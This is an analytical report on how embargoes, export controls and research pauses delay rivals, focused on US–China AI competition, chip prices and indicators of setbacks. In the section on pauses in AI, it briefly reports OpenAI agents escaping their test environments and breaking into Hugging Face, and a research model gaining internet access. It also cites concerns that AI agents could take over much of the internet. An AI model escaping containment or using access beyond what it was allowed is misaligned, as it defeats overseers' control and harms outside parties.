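| Denied good | Delay claimed at the time | Later estimate | Way round the embargo |
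|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how for India's engine | Two years (ISRO's chairman) | 11 to 17 years | Learning to make it |
| Supercomputers for the Soviet Union | – | Up to nine years or more | Weaker Soviet machines |
| Foreign satellites for Chinese rockets | – | About six years | A European design without the controlled parts |
| Fast computers in the mid-1990s | – | At most one to three years | Ordinary computers caught up |
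| Intel chips for Tianhe-2 | – | One to three years for that machine, none for China | A home-made accelerator |
| Chips for Russian missiles | Production "nearly ceased" | Less than a year | Front companies abroad |

The short delays occurred where the target could buy the good from another supplier. Missiles use ordinary chips, which are mass-produced and small enough to carry in a suitcase. Cold War supercomputers were large, and Cray, the leading maker, delivered an average of seven a year, so officials could track each one.

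When no seller will help, the delay depends on how much the target can learn from a finished example. Soviet engineers could copy a microprocessor in four to six years, but disk drives, which need precise mechanics and good magnetic materials, took them about ten. India had a finished rocket engine and still needed 16 years to fly its own. Disk drives and rocket engines also needed good materials from many other factories, which the plant in Yerevan failed to get.

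ASML's EUV machines, which depend on thousands of suppliers, are also hard to replace. Finished AI chips are more like the chips in Russian missiles, because buyers can smuggle them or rent them abroad. American controls on China restrict both, so the historical cases suggest a short delay for Chinese companies that only need to use advanced chips and a much longer one for those trying to make them.

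## Pauses and moratoria

A pause usually slows the party that adopts it, whereas an embargo withholds something from a rival. A pause slows a rival only to the extent that the rival learns from the pausing party's work. An analyst therefore has to estimate both how much the pause delays the party that adopts it and how much of that delay reaches the rival because there is less to copy.

The leader's own delay is usually shorter than the pause. A laboratory that stops training models can still order chips, prepare data and plan experiments. The *recoverable part* of a pause is the lost time that this preparation lets the laboratory regain after it resumes. The growth rates used earlier give a rough estimate of its size. Training compute grows about 4.2-fold a year and better methods add a factor of about 3.4, so compute provides roughly 54% of yearly progress on a logarithmic scale. Suppose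 a laboratory stops all research for six months but keeps buying chips. When it resumes, it lacks only the better methods it would have developed, so it has lost 46% of six months, or a little under three months. The loss would be smaller if researchers kept running small experiments, and larger if investors refused to pay for idle chips.

### Pauses in biology and nuclear testing

The best-measured case is the American limit on stem cell funding. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines. Private and state money could still pay for work on new lines. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern counted the papers that built on the field's founding work. They compared American output with foreign output, and stem cell research with other fields, including RNA interference,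 a technique for switching genes off.

American output of papers fell 35 to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output then recovered, led by elite American universities and by Americans who worked with foreign partners. A shortfall of that size over two years equals eight to ten months' worth of papers. This was a one-off delay in papers, not in treatments. The comparison may overstate the delay, because foreign scientists may have taken up topics that Americans dropped.

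No comparable figure exists for the pause in recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety rules. Scientists in other countries also observed it, so there was no unrestricted group for comparison.

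The rules that followed the moratorium probably affected the race to make human insulin in bacteria more than the moratorium itself did. Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) describes that race. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard worked with natural human genes, which required the strictest containment, and in 1978 it had to take its experiment to a military laboratory in England. Scientists working with Genentech won by building the gene chemically, which avoided the strictest rules. The restrictions slowed Gilbert's team but did not necessarily delay insulin.

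In October 2014, the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research that could make influenza and the SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding 38 months later, in December 2017. According to Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, the pause stopped 21 projects, and the agency later exempted ten. The remaining 11 could have lost up to 38 months each, but nobody has published an estimate of how much the pause delayed the field. The pause did not apply to laboratories funded by other governments.

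Nuclear testing shows that a country can recover more of the time lost to a pause if it prepares to resume. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in autumn 1958. France, which had not joined them, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States tested underground within two weeks but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviets. Both countries had paused for almost the same time, but the Soviet Union had prepared a long series of tests in advance. President Kennedy concluded in March 1962 that the United States should know enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". Historians can't say how many months the moratorium delayed any weapon, because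 designers on both sides kept working.

### Pauses in AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called in an open letter for all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so, and no one has measured any delay caused by the letter. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

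The first known pauses at a leading laboratory came in 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI also paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

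In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that failed training runs, two forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back "weeks to months". The pauses add up to 25 days at most, so any further delay must have come from the failed runs and the cancelled release. Benchmarks could not confirm even a 25-day delay. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by 14 points a year, or about one point every 25 days, while the margin of error on a single model's score can be three points either way.

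Anthropic's interruption affected users rather than training. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement for foreign users of Mythos and Fable. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning. The models returned on 1 July, 19 days later.

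The directive did not stop Anthropic from developing new models, and nobody has measured any delay to its research. It did cut off anyone training on Fable's answers. Fable 5 was publicly available for only about 18 of the 37 days between its release and the announcement of Kimi K3, which makes it even less likely that distillation from Fable explains much of K3's ability.

### Whom withholding a model delays

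Withholding a finished model delays different users by different amounts. Commey compares sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, with the many organisations that defend computer systems. A group that finds substitutes for the withheld model at a rate of λ per year has an average wait of 1/λ years, as before, and the share of the group that has one after t years is

a(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

The table uses the model's baseline rates.

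| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Share with a substitute after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | Very long | About 0% |

Withholding the model delays defenders by about four and a half months more than the sophisticated attackers it is meant to stop. Releasing it at once would give access to the 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders who would otherwise still lack it after a year, but also to opportunistic attackers, almost none of whom would have found a substitute. The ranking of the policies depends on how much harm the opportunistic attackers would do, so these estimates don't support release in general.

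Commey also considers giving the model to selected defenders first and to everyone else later. This helps only if the defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need six months on average and the public release comes after six months (both invented numbers), a given defender has about a 52% chance of finishing in time at Commey's attacker rate of 0.95.

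All these rates are assumptions, including the crucial one that attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. Whether that was true in 2026 probably depended on the capability. The best open-weight models were four to ten months behind in hacking, depending on the test, so attackers could expect a substitute for most skills within a year. But Kimi K3 never gained full control of a browser in tests where the strongest closed models often did.

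### Amodei's proposal

The incidents of summer 2026 prompted a proposal from within the industry to slow AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also worried that within six to twelve months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

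Under Amodei's proposal, companies would keep training models but would take the time to make them safe and let outsiders check. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He suggests legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, and he wants Washington to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China. Anthropic has already begun to work with embedded evaluators.

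OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down. The leading company gains if everyone slows down, because its lead lasts longer. This incentive doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it is a reason for someone other than the leader to set the pace.

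### What would happen to China's lag

tilmanr and Schaeffer asked in December 2026 what the gap between the United States and China would look like if American companies slowed down and China did not agree to. The answer depends on how much of China's capability is homegrown and how much comes from the United States. The American part includes practice environments bought for reinforcement learning and researchers who return from the United States, as well as smuggled chips and distillation.

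A slowdown would shrink only some of the American contribution to a rival's progress. Distillation and help from American models depend on new models coming out, but smuggled chips would keep arriving. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and is comparatively easy to stop.

Nobody has measured what share of a Chinese model's ability depends on American releases, so the available figures are guesses. Just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the independent researcher Gavin Leech published a rough breakdown of where its capabilities came from. The essay *America First* uses this breakdown to argue that slowing American models alone would probably slow open models elsewhere, even without a treaty, but it calls the argument speculation and says it is unclear how confident Leech is in the estimates. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast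 US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation, and some stressed the model's own technical innovations. The blogger thezvi, however, considers K3 "somewhat distilled".

Opponents of a slowdown reply that China would catch up. To see what that assumes, suppose American companies work at half speed for two years, making six months of progress a year as measured at their old pace. Their starting lead, measured the same way, is 8.2 months, the steady lag in Gan's model of a follower that learns from the leader.

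- **All homegrown.** Chinese companies need nothing from the United States and keep making 12 months of progress a year. The lead shrinks by six months a year.
- **A mixture.** Chinese companies' own research adds 0.13 months of progress a month, and learning from the Americans closes 10.6% of the remaining gap every month, as in Gan's calibration. The lead moves towards (0.5 − 0.13)/0.106, or 3.5 months.
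- **All copied.** Chinese companies reproduce every American advance 8.2 months after it happens. They keep their old pace for the first 8.2 months, while they work through advances from before the slowdown, and then fall to half speed.

| Chinese progress | American lead after one year | After two years | Progress China loses over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All homegrown | 2.2 months | China leads by 3.8 | None |
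| A mixture | 4.8 months | 3.9 months | 7.7 months |
| All copied | 4.1 months | 4.1 months | 7.9 months |

If China's progress is homegrown, China overtakes the United States after about 16 months. In the other two cases it never does, because its progress slows too. But even if China only copies, the American lead roughly halves in the first year, because China has a backlog of earlier American work to absorb. Most of the delay to China comes in the second year, so a slowdown of a few months would shrink American companies' lead while barely slowing China.

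The backlog may also last longer than in the example. CNAS (2026) notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distil them from that developer's model.

American companies could also slow their public releases more than their internal research, as *America First* suggests. Chinese developers would then have less to copy while the real American lead held steady. The measured lag would understate the real one, as scaling01 thinks it did for Kimi K3.

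### Whether compute would protect the lead

Parrack doubts that China could keep up the full American pace on its own. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Extra chips speed up research less than proportionally, so Parrack estimates that the American laboratory's research is about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Without American help, the Chinese laboratory would then work at a little over half the American pace. An American laboratory slowed to half speed would progress at about the same rate, and the lead would barely change. If these estimates are right, the all-homegrown row of the table is far too pessimistic for the United States.

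Parrack adds that a steadier pace might barely slow progress overall if it prevents setbacks like OpenAI's. It would also give laboratories time to protect their secrets, which a rival could otherwise steal, erasing much of the lead overnight. No laboratory has shown that a slower pace avoids enough setbacks to make up for the lost time.

Compute figures vary between sources. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, from November 2026, puts US compute capacity at about seven times China's and the US lead at six to nine months. The gap between individual companies can be larger. For example, Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

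One objection Parrack considers is that the 3.5-to-one advantage would disappear if Beijing pooled the country's chips. A single national project would have more compute than the American laboratory if the laboratory's Chinese counterpart holds less than about 29% of China's compute. American companies could pool their chips in response, but they compete with one another and antitrust law may be an obstacle.

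Smaller safety measures would cause far less delay than a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten estimates that current and likely American safety rules add 1 to 2% to the cost of training, which would cut a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold. By the formula used earlier, a 2% increase in cost would cause a loss of about five days, and a 10% increase a little over three weeks. The post also notes that most people who call for a full pause want a mutual one, enforced by a treaty that China signs. In that case, the danger is that one party prepares in secret, as the Soviet Union did before it resumed nuclear testing in September 1961.

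The case for a unilateral American slowdown depends heavily on the chip controls. Rhodium Group projects that the ratio of American to Chinese compute would be three in 2030 if American policy were lenient and Chinese chipmaking grew quickly. If the ratio fell from nine to three, a single American laboratory's compute advantage would fall in proportion, from 3.5 to about 1.2. Its research would then be less than 10% faster than its Chinese counterpart's, and at half speed it would fall behind.

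## Which indicators register a setback

Whether American companies could slow down without falling behind depends on how well the chip controls are working, and officials would want to know that before the next Chinese model comes out. Model scores arrive too late for this, so analysts also watch *indicators*, observable quantities that may change when a programme slows.

A good indicator changes before capability does. Analysts can separate the intervention's effect on it from other causes, such as a worldwide boom in demand. Neither side can easily distort it, and outsiders can observe it. A "yes" in any column of the table favors the indicator.

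| Indicator | Moves before capability? | Separable from other causes? | Hard to distort? | Visible to outsiders? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark lag | No | Poorly | Partly, with private tests | Yes | Estimates for Kimi K3 ran from zero to six months |
| Largest training run | By months | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Epoch AI found that the American lead in training compute grew while the benchmark lag held steady |
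| Installed compute | Yes | Partly | No, smugglers hide chips | Partly | ChinaTalk trusts its total only to within a factor of ten |
| Chip yields and volumes | By a year or more | Fairly well | No, makers keep them secret | Partly | Huawei made four times as many AI chips in 2025 as Washington forecast |
| Imports of chipmaking tools | By years | Poorly, because buyers stockpile | Yes | Yes | American toolmakers' sales fell for almost three quarters, then jumped in 2023 |
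| Prices of restricted chips | By months | Well, if compared with prices abroad | Partly | Yes | A B300 server rose from 1.2 to 1.9 times the American price within months |
| Rationed services | Sometimes | Poorly | Partly | Yes, at once | DeepSeek stopped taking payments two months before the H20 rule |
| Postponed releases | Yes | Partly | No | Only through leaks | DeepSeek's R2 missed May 2025 and never appeared under that name |
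| Cloud companies' investment | By up to a year | Poorly | Yes, in audited accounts | Yes, quarterly | Tencent invested less than planned in 2025 and blamed chip supply |
| Job advertisements | Sometimes | Poorly | Partly | Yes | Growth in Chinese AI job postings reached 74.1% in 2025 |
| Patents and papers | Unclear | Only with a comparison group | No | Yes, after a long wait | Studies of blacklisted firms disagree even on the direction |
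| Developers' statements | Sometimes | No | No | Yes | Z.ai's Tang Jie suggested the gap was widening months before Kimi K3 narrowed it |

Prices come closest to passing all four tests, although they measure a shortage of chips and not a delay in capability.

### Chip prices

Rental prices in China showed no scarcity two years after the first chip rules. According to GZERO Media, Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour in 2024 for a server with eight Nvidia A100 chips, which the United States had banned from sale to China, while American data centres charged about $10. These prices fit the chip counts, which suggest that the early rules kept little compute out of China.

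By 2026 the situation had changed. The table shows the price of a server with eight B300s, advanced Nvidia chips that are also banned from export to China. The first two rows come from Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) of Reuters, converted at their exchange rate. The third comes from Financial Times interviews with traders, summarised in OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*, and the last from Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

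| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 million yuan ($590,000) | About $500,000 | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | About 7 million yuan ($1 million) | About $550,000 | 1.9 |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | About $400,000 | 2.8 |
| November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | – | 5 to 6 |

The ratio of the Chinese price to the American price is a better indicator than the Chinese price alone, because worldwide demand for AI chips raises prices in both countries. However, the sources give different American prices. If the American price was the $550,000 that Reuters reported in April, the June ratio would be 2, so prices in China may have risen little between April and June. The November figure is the highest asking price, not a typical one.

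Reuters' sources linked the rise in early 2026 to the American prosecution of a Supermicro co-founder in March, which dried up the grey market. They also cited strong Chinese demand and uncertainty over the H200. Beijing's actions affect the ratio too. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that five-year-old A100 servers roughly tripled in price in June, to as much as $82,000. A Chinese customs freeze had coincided with the American crackdown, and some buyers turned to gaming chips.

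Rents rose much less than purchase prices. Renting a B300 server in China cost up to 190,000 yuan a month in April, or about $4.80 per chip per hour. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, put the rent for Nvidia's chips of that generation at $4.08, after a 48% rise in 60 days. The Chinese rent was about 17% higher, while the purchase price was almost 90% higher. The contracts may not match exactly, but the gap between those two premiums is large. One likely reason is that the price of a smuggled server includes the seller's legal risk and depends on how many more servers can get in, while rents depend on the whole stock in the country. An analyst who looked only at purchase prices would overestimate the shortage.

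Chinese GPU rents also need to be compared with rents abroad, because a rise in China may not be caused by tighter controls. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) reported that H100 rents in China rose 20 to 30% between October 2025 and spring 2026, but SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found a 40% rise in its H100 rental index over roughly the same period. TrendForce's sources attributed the increase in China to higher prices for memory and other parts, and to a surge in the use of AI models. Tencent and Alibaba also raised their cloud prices that spring, while their competitor JD Cloud promised not to.

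Sellers can inflate the prices they advertise. *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026), from the market-price publisher SMM, reported that the monthly rent for an H200 server had risen in August to 140,000 yuan, from between 120,000 and 135,000. For at least one of its rental series, SMM warns that it records advertised prices, not the prices buyers pay.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips offers a clearer test, because it should raise prices inside China and lower them outside, whereas a change in worldwide demand would move both in the same direction. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that within days of the rule, sellers were offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres that serve Chinese companies. According to *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (The Business Times, 2026), the rent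 for a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Meanwhile, vendors in Shenzhen were asking several times the American price for B300 servers. Two facts weaken this evidence: rents abroad had already begun to fall in October, before the rule, and the people who described the glut run marketplaces for computing power.

### Rationed services and postponed releases

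Rationing shows that a company has too few chips for its users, but not why. On 6 February 2025, DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from developers who ran its models over the internet, citing a shortage of servers. It resumed about three weeks later. R1 had just made it famous, and demand had risen far faster than any company could add chips. American laboratories, which face no export controls, have also run short. Tunguz reports outages at Anthropic and cancelled products at OpenAI in 2026.

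RAND suggests that less obvious signs of a shortage include few companies working at the frontier and few models in training at once. By that measure, China had not faced a severe shortage by mid-2026, since at least four companies were still training competing models.

A postponed release is the only indicator that comes with its own counterfactual, the company's planned date. The best-known case is DeepSeek's R2, the expected successor to R1. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that R2 missed its planned May release mainly because DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers in its offices. The Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train on those chips. After the failure, it went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. The Information had given another reason in June, that DeepSeek's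 founder, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with the model's performance.

Even with a planned date, the length of the delay is unclear because DeepSeek never released a model called R2. The delay was about three months if measured to V3.1, released in August 2025, and eleven if measured to V4, released in April 2026. The cause is also unclear. If the Financial Times is right, Chinese industrial policy caused the delay directly, and American controls contributed only to the extent that they prompted that policy. Companies also miss release dates for ordinary reasons, so an analyst needs to know how often they did so before the intervention.

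### Job advertisements

Counts of job advertisements have not been a useful sign of setbacks. Growth in Chinese AI job postings rose from 8.5% in 2023 to 74.1% in 2025 while chip rules tightened, according to data from the recruitment site Boss Zhipin in Caixin's *China's AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026). A company short of chips may even hire more engineers to get more out of the chips it has.

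The text of the advertisements is more useful. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) examines those of six leading Chinese AI companies. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up inference with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which shows that it still relied on Nvidia chips. For another job it preferred people who knew chips from Huawei or the Chinese designer Cambricon. Z.ai advertised that it had trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips, but that model has only 16 billion parameters, perhaps a tenth to a hundredth as many as Z.ai's largest models. DeepSeek was hiring for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and MiniMax and Moonshot were hiring for data centres of their own.

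Wu and colleagues' best guess is that Chinese companies often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the initial training of large models. They found nothing in the job advertisements about chips rented abroad, and the advertisements don't reveal how much compute any company has. If a company started hiring people to train its largest models on Huawei chips, that could be an early sign that it expected to run short of Nvidia chips, but it could equally mean that Huawei's chips had become good enough. Other changes in hiring only reveal strategy. The 17 openings in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek's Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) showed DeepSeek moving into AI agents, which is little evidence about its chip supply.

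### What developers say

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang Wenfeng said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 within about six months. Liang may have been right that chips were its main constraint, but predicting a growing lag from his remark would have been wrong for those two models.

Early in 2026, Tang Jie, who leads Z.ai, said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. Epoch AI's index was consistent with this for a while, as the lag of DeepSeek's best model grew from seven and a half months in December 2025 to eight and a half in April 2026. Then Kimi K3 appeared in July with a lag of about five months. Tang may also have been describing something that public scores don't capture, such as the models American companies had not yet released.

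A company's statements to investors deserve more weight than an interview, because misleading investors can bring legal trouble. In November 2025 Tencent told investors that it would invest less that year than it had forecast, and blamed the supply of AI chips. This is useful evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show who caused it, since Beijing was by then also discouraging Nvidia purchases.

### The H20 rule, indicator by indicator

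On 9 April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Nvidia (2025) disclosed that the government said it was concerned the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that the rule would last for the "indefinite future". The episode is a useful test because the rule had a clear start date and covered a well-defined product.

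| When | Indicator | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | Nvidia's share price | Fell almost 7% in after-hours trading |
| From May | Grey-market supply | Vendors openly advertised B200s, which the rules already banned |
| 28 May | Nvidia's accounts | A $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and commitments to buy parts |
| June to August | Postponed releases | Reports that DeepSeek's R2 was late |
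| November | Cloud companies' investment | Tencent invested less than planned |
| December | Benchmark lag | DeepSeek's V3.2 trailed by 7.5 months, against one to four for R1 |
| All year | Job advertisements | Growth accelerated |

Nvidia's share price, which Fortune (2025) reported, moved first, but it reflects what investors think the rule will cost the company. A ban that cost Nvidia billions might barely slow China if Chinese companies found substitutes.

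From May, Chinese vendors promoted B200s on social media and offered testing and after-sales support, according to Lee and Li's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*. The Financial Times found that at least US$1 billion of restricted chips entered China in the three months after the U.S. rule, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025).

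Nvidia's accounts allow a rough estimate of the shortage. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 sales in the next. Assuming a price of $12,000 a chip, that loss is about 670,000 H20s, or 100,000 H100-equivalents. If a server with eight B200s cost about as much as a B300 server did in late 2025, the $1 billion of smuggled chips came to roughly 34,000 H100-equivalents and replaced about a third of the loss.

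By the formula used earlier, losing 100,000 H100-equivalents from a stock of 2.8 million delays training by about nine days. The 2.8 million is ChinaTalk's count from early 2026. China's stock was smaller in mid-2025, so the delay could have been two or three weeks. No benchmark could detect a delay that short. Since the H20 was mainly useful for inference, the shortage should have affected services more than model scores.

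The increase in DeepSeek's lag, from between one and four months in January to seven and a half in December, is a misleading indicator because the withheld H20s were too few to explain more than a small part of it. R1 was also released unusually close behind the American models, and a lag of seven and a half months is near the Chinese average since 2023.

The later responses are also hard to attribute to the American rule, because from July Beijing rather than Washington was holding back H20 sales. Fortune (2025) reported in September that China had banned purchases of Nvidia chips, and small legal shipments resumed only a year later (Fadilpasic, 2026). Only the share price, the accounts and the grey market responded clearly while the American rule was the main obstacle. Tencent's shortfall in November came after both governments had acted, and the reports about R2 cited Huawei's chips and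 the quality of the model.

### Which indicators to use

The ratio of Chinese to foreign prices for the same server is the best early warning, with rents as a check on purchase prices. Both are available within weeks. Reports of missed release dates are a useful second indicator if several companies are late at once, since a single company may be late because of its own problems.

To estimate the size of the effect, analysts need to count the installed compute route by route and convert it into months, and also measure the lag at release on both public and private tests. The compute estimate and the measured lag will often disagree, and a gap as wide as the one in the H20 case strongly suggests that something other than the rule changed the lag.

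To judge how long a setback will last, analysts need indicators of whether the rival is replacing what it lost. For AI chips, these are the output and yields of Chinese factories, and which chips companies use to train their largest models. *From Chips to LLMs* (Kumar and Sahu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek built V4 to run on Chinese chips from the start, and that eight Chinese chipmakers had adapted their hardware to it by the day it came out. Sources disagree about which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, so this is evidence of recovery in inference but not yet in training.

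The factories are further behind. According to the Asia Society, SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent, and its yields are about a third as high. If the extra cost is per wafer, each working chip costs more than four times as much. A fall in that multiple over several years would show that a delay in chipmaking was fading, but a single new phone chip would be weak evidence. For models, three or more successive releases are a better guide than one, because a single release can be unusually early or late.

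### A delay claim that can be checked

Most claims like "the rule set China back by a year" can't be tested, because they leave out the capability, the date and the counterfactual. A testable claim includes all three, along with a range and an observation that would refute it. The table gives an example for the November 2026 rule on rented chips. Its range of four to eight months is illustrative, centered on the six months that halving China's compute would add.

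| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability | The best score that any publicly released American model had on Epoch AI's index on 19 November 2026, when the rule took effect |
| Counterfactual | Every other control, and the crackdown on distillation, goes ahead, but Chinese companies can still rent chips abroad. A Chinese model matches the score after 11 months, in October 2027 |
| Range | The rule adds four to eight months |
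| Date | A Chinese model matches the score between 19 February and 19 June 2028 |
| Refuting observation | A Chinese model matches the score before 19 February 2028 |

The 11 months come from scaling01, whose trend lines gave that figure in July for matching Mythos Preview, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. For the score in the example, that range ends at about 30 January 2028. A smaller claimed delay, such as two months, would predict a match in December 2027, which is inside the range. A match then would not be evidence that the rule had caused any delay.

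Fixing the score in advance keeps later changes in the American pace from affecting the test. The analyst also has to name the version of the index, because Epoch AI revises its scores. The test should also specify whether a company's announcement counts or only a release.

scaling01 made its projection before the crackdown on distillation, so a match in spring 2028 could result from either the chip rule or the crackdown. The claim should therefore also include the earlier comparison between companies. If those that rented most of their compute abroad slow no more than the others, the analyst should withdraw the claim that the chip rule caused the delay, even if the date was right.
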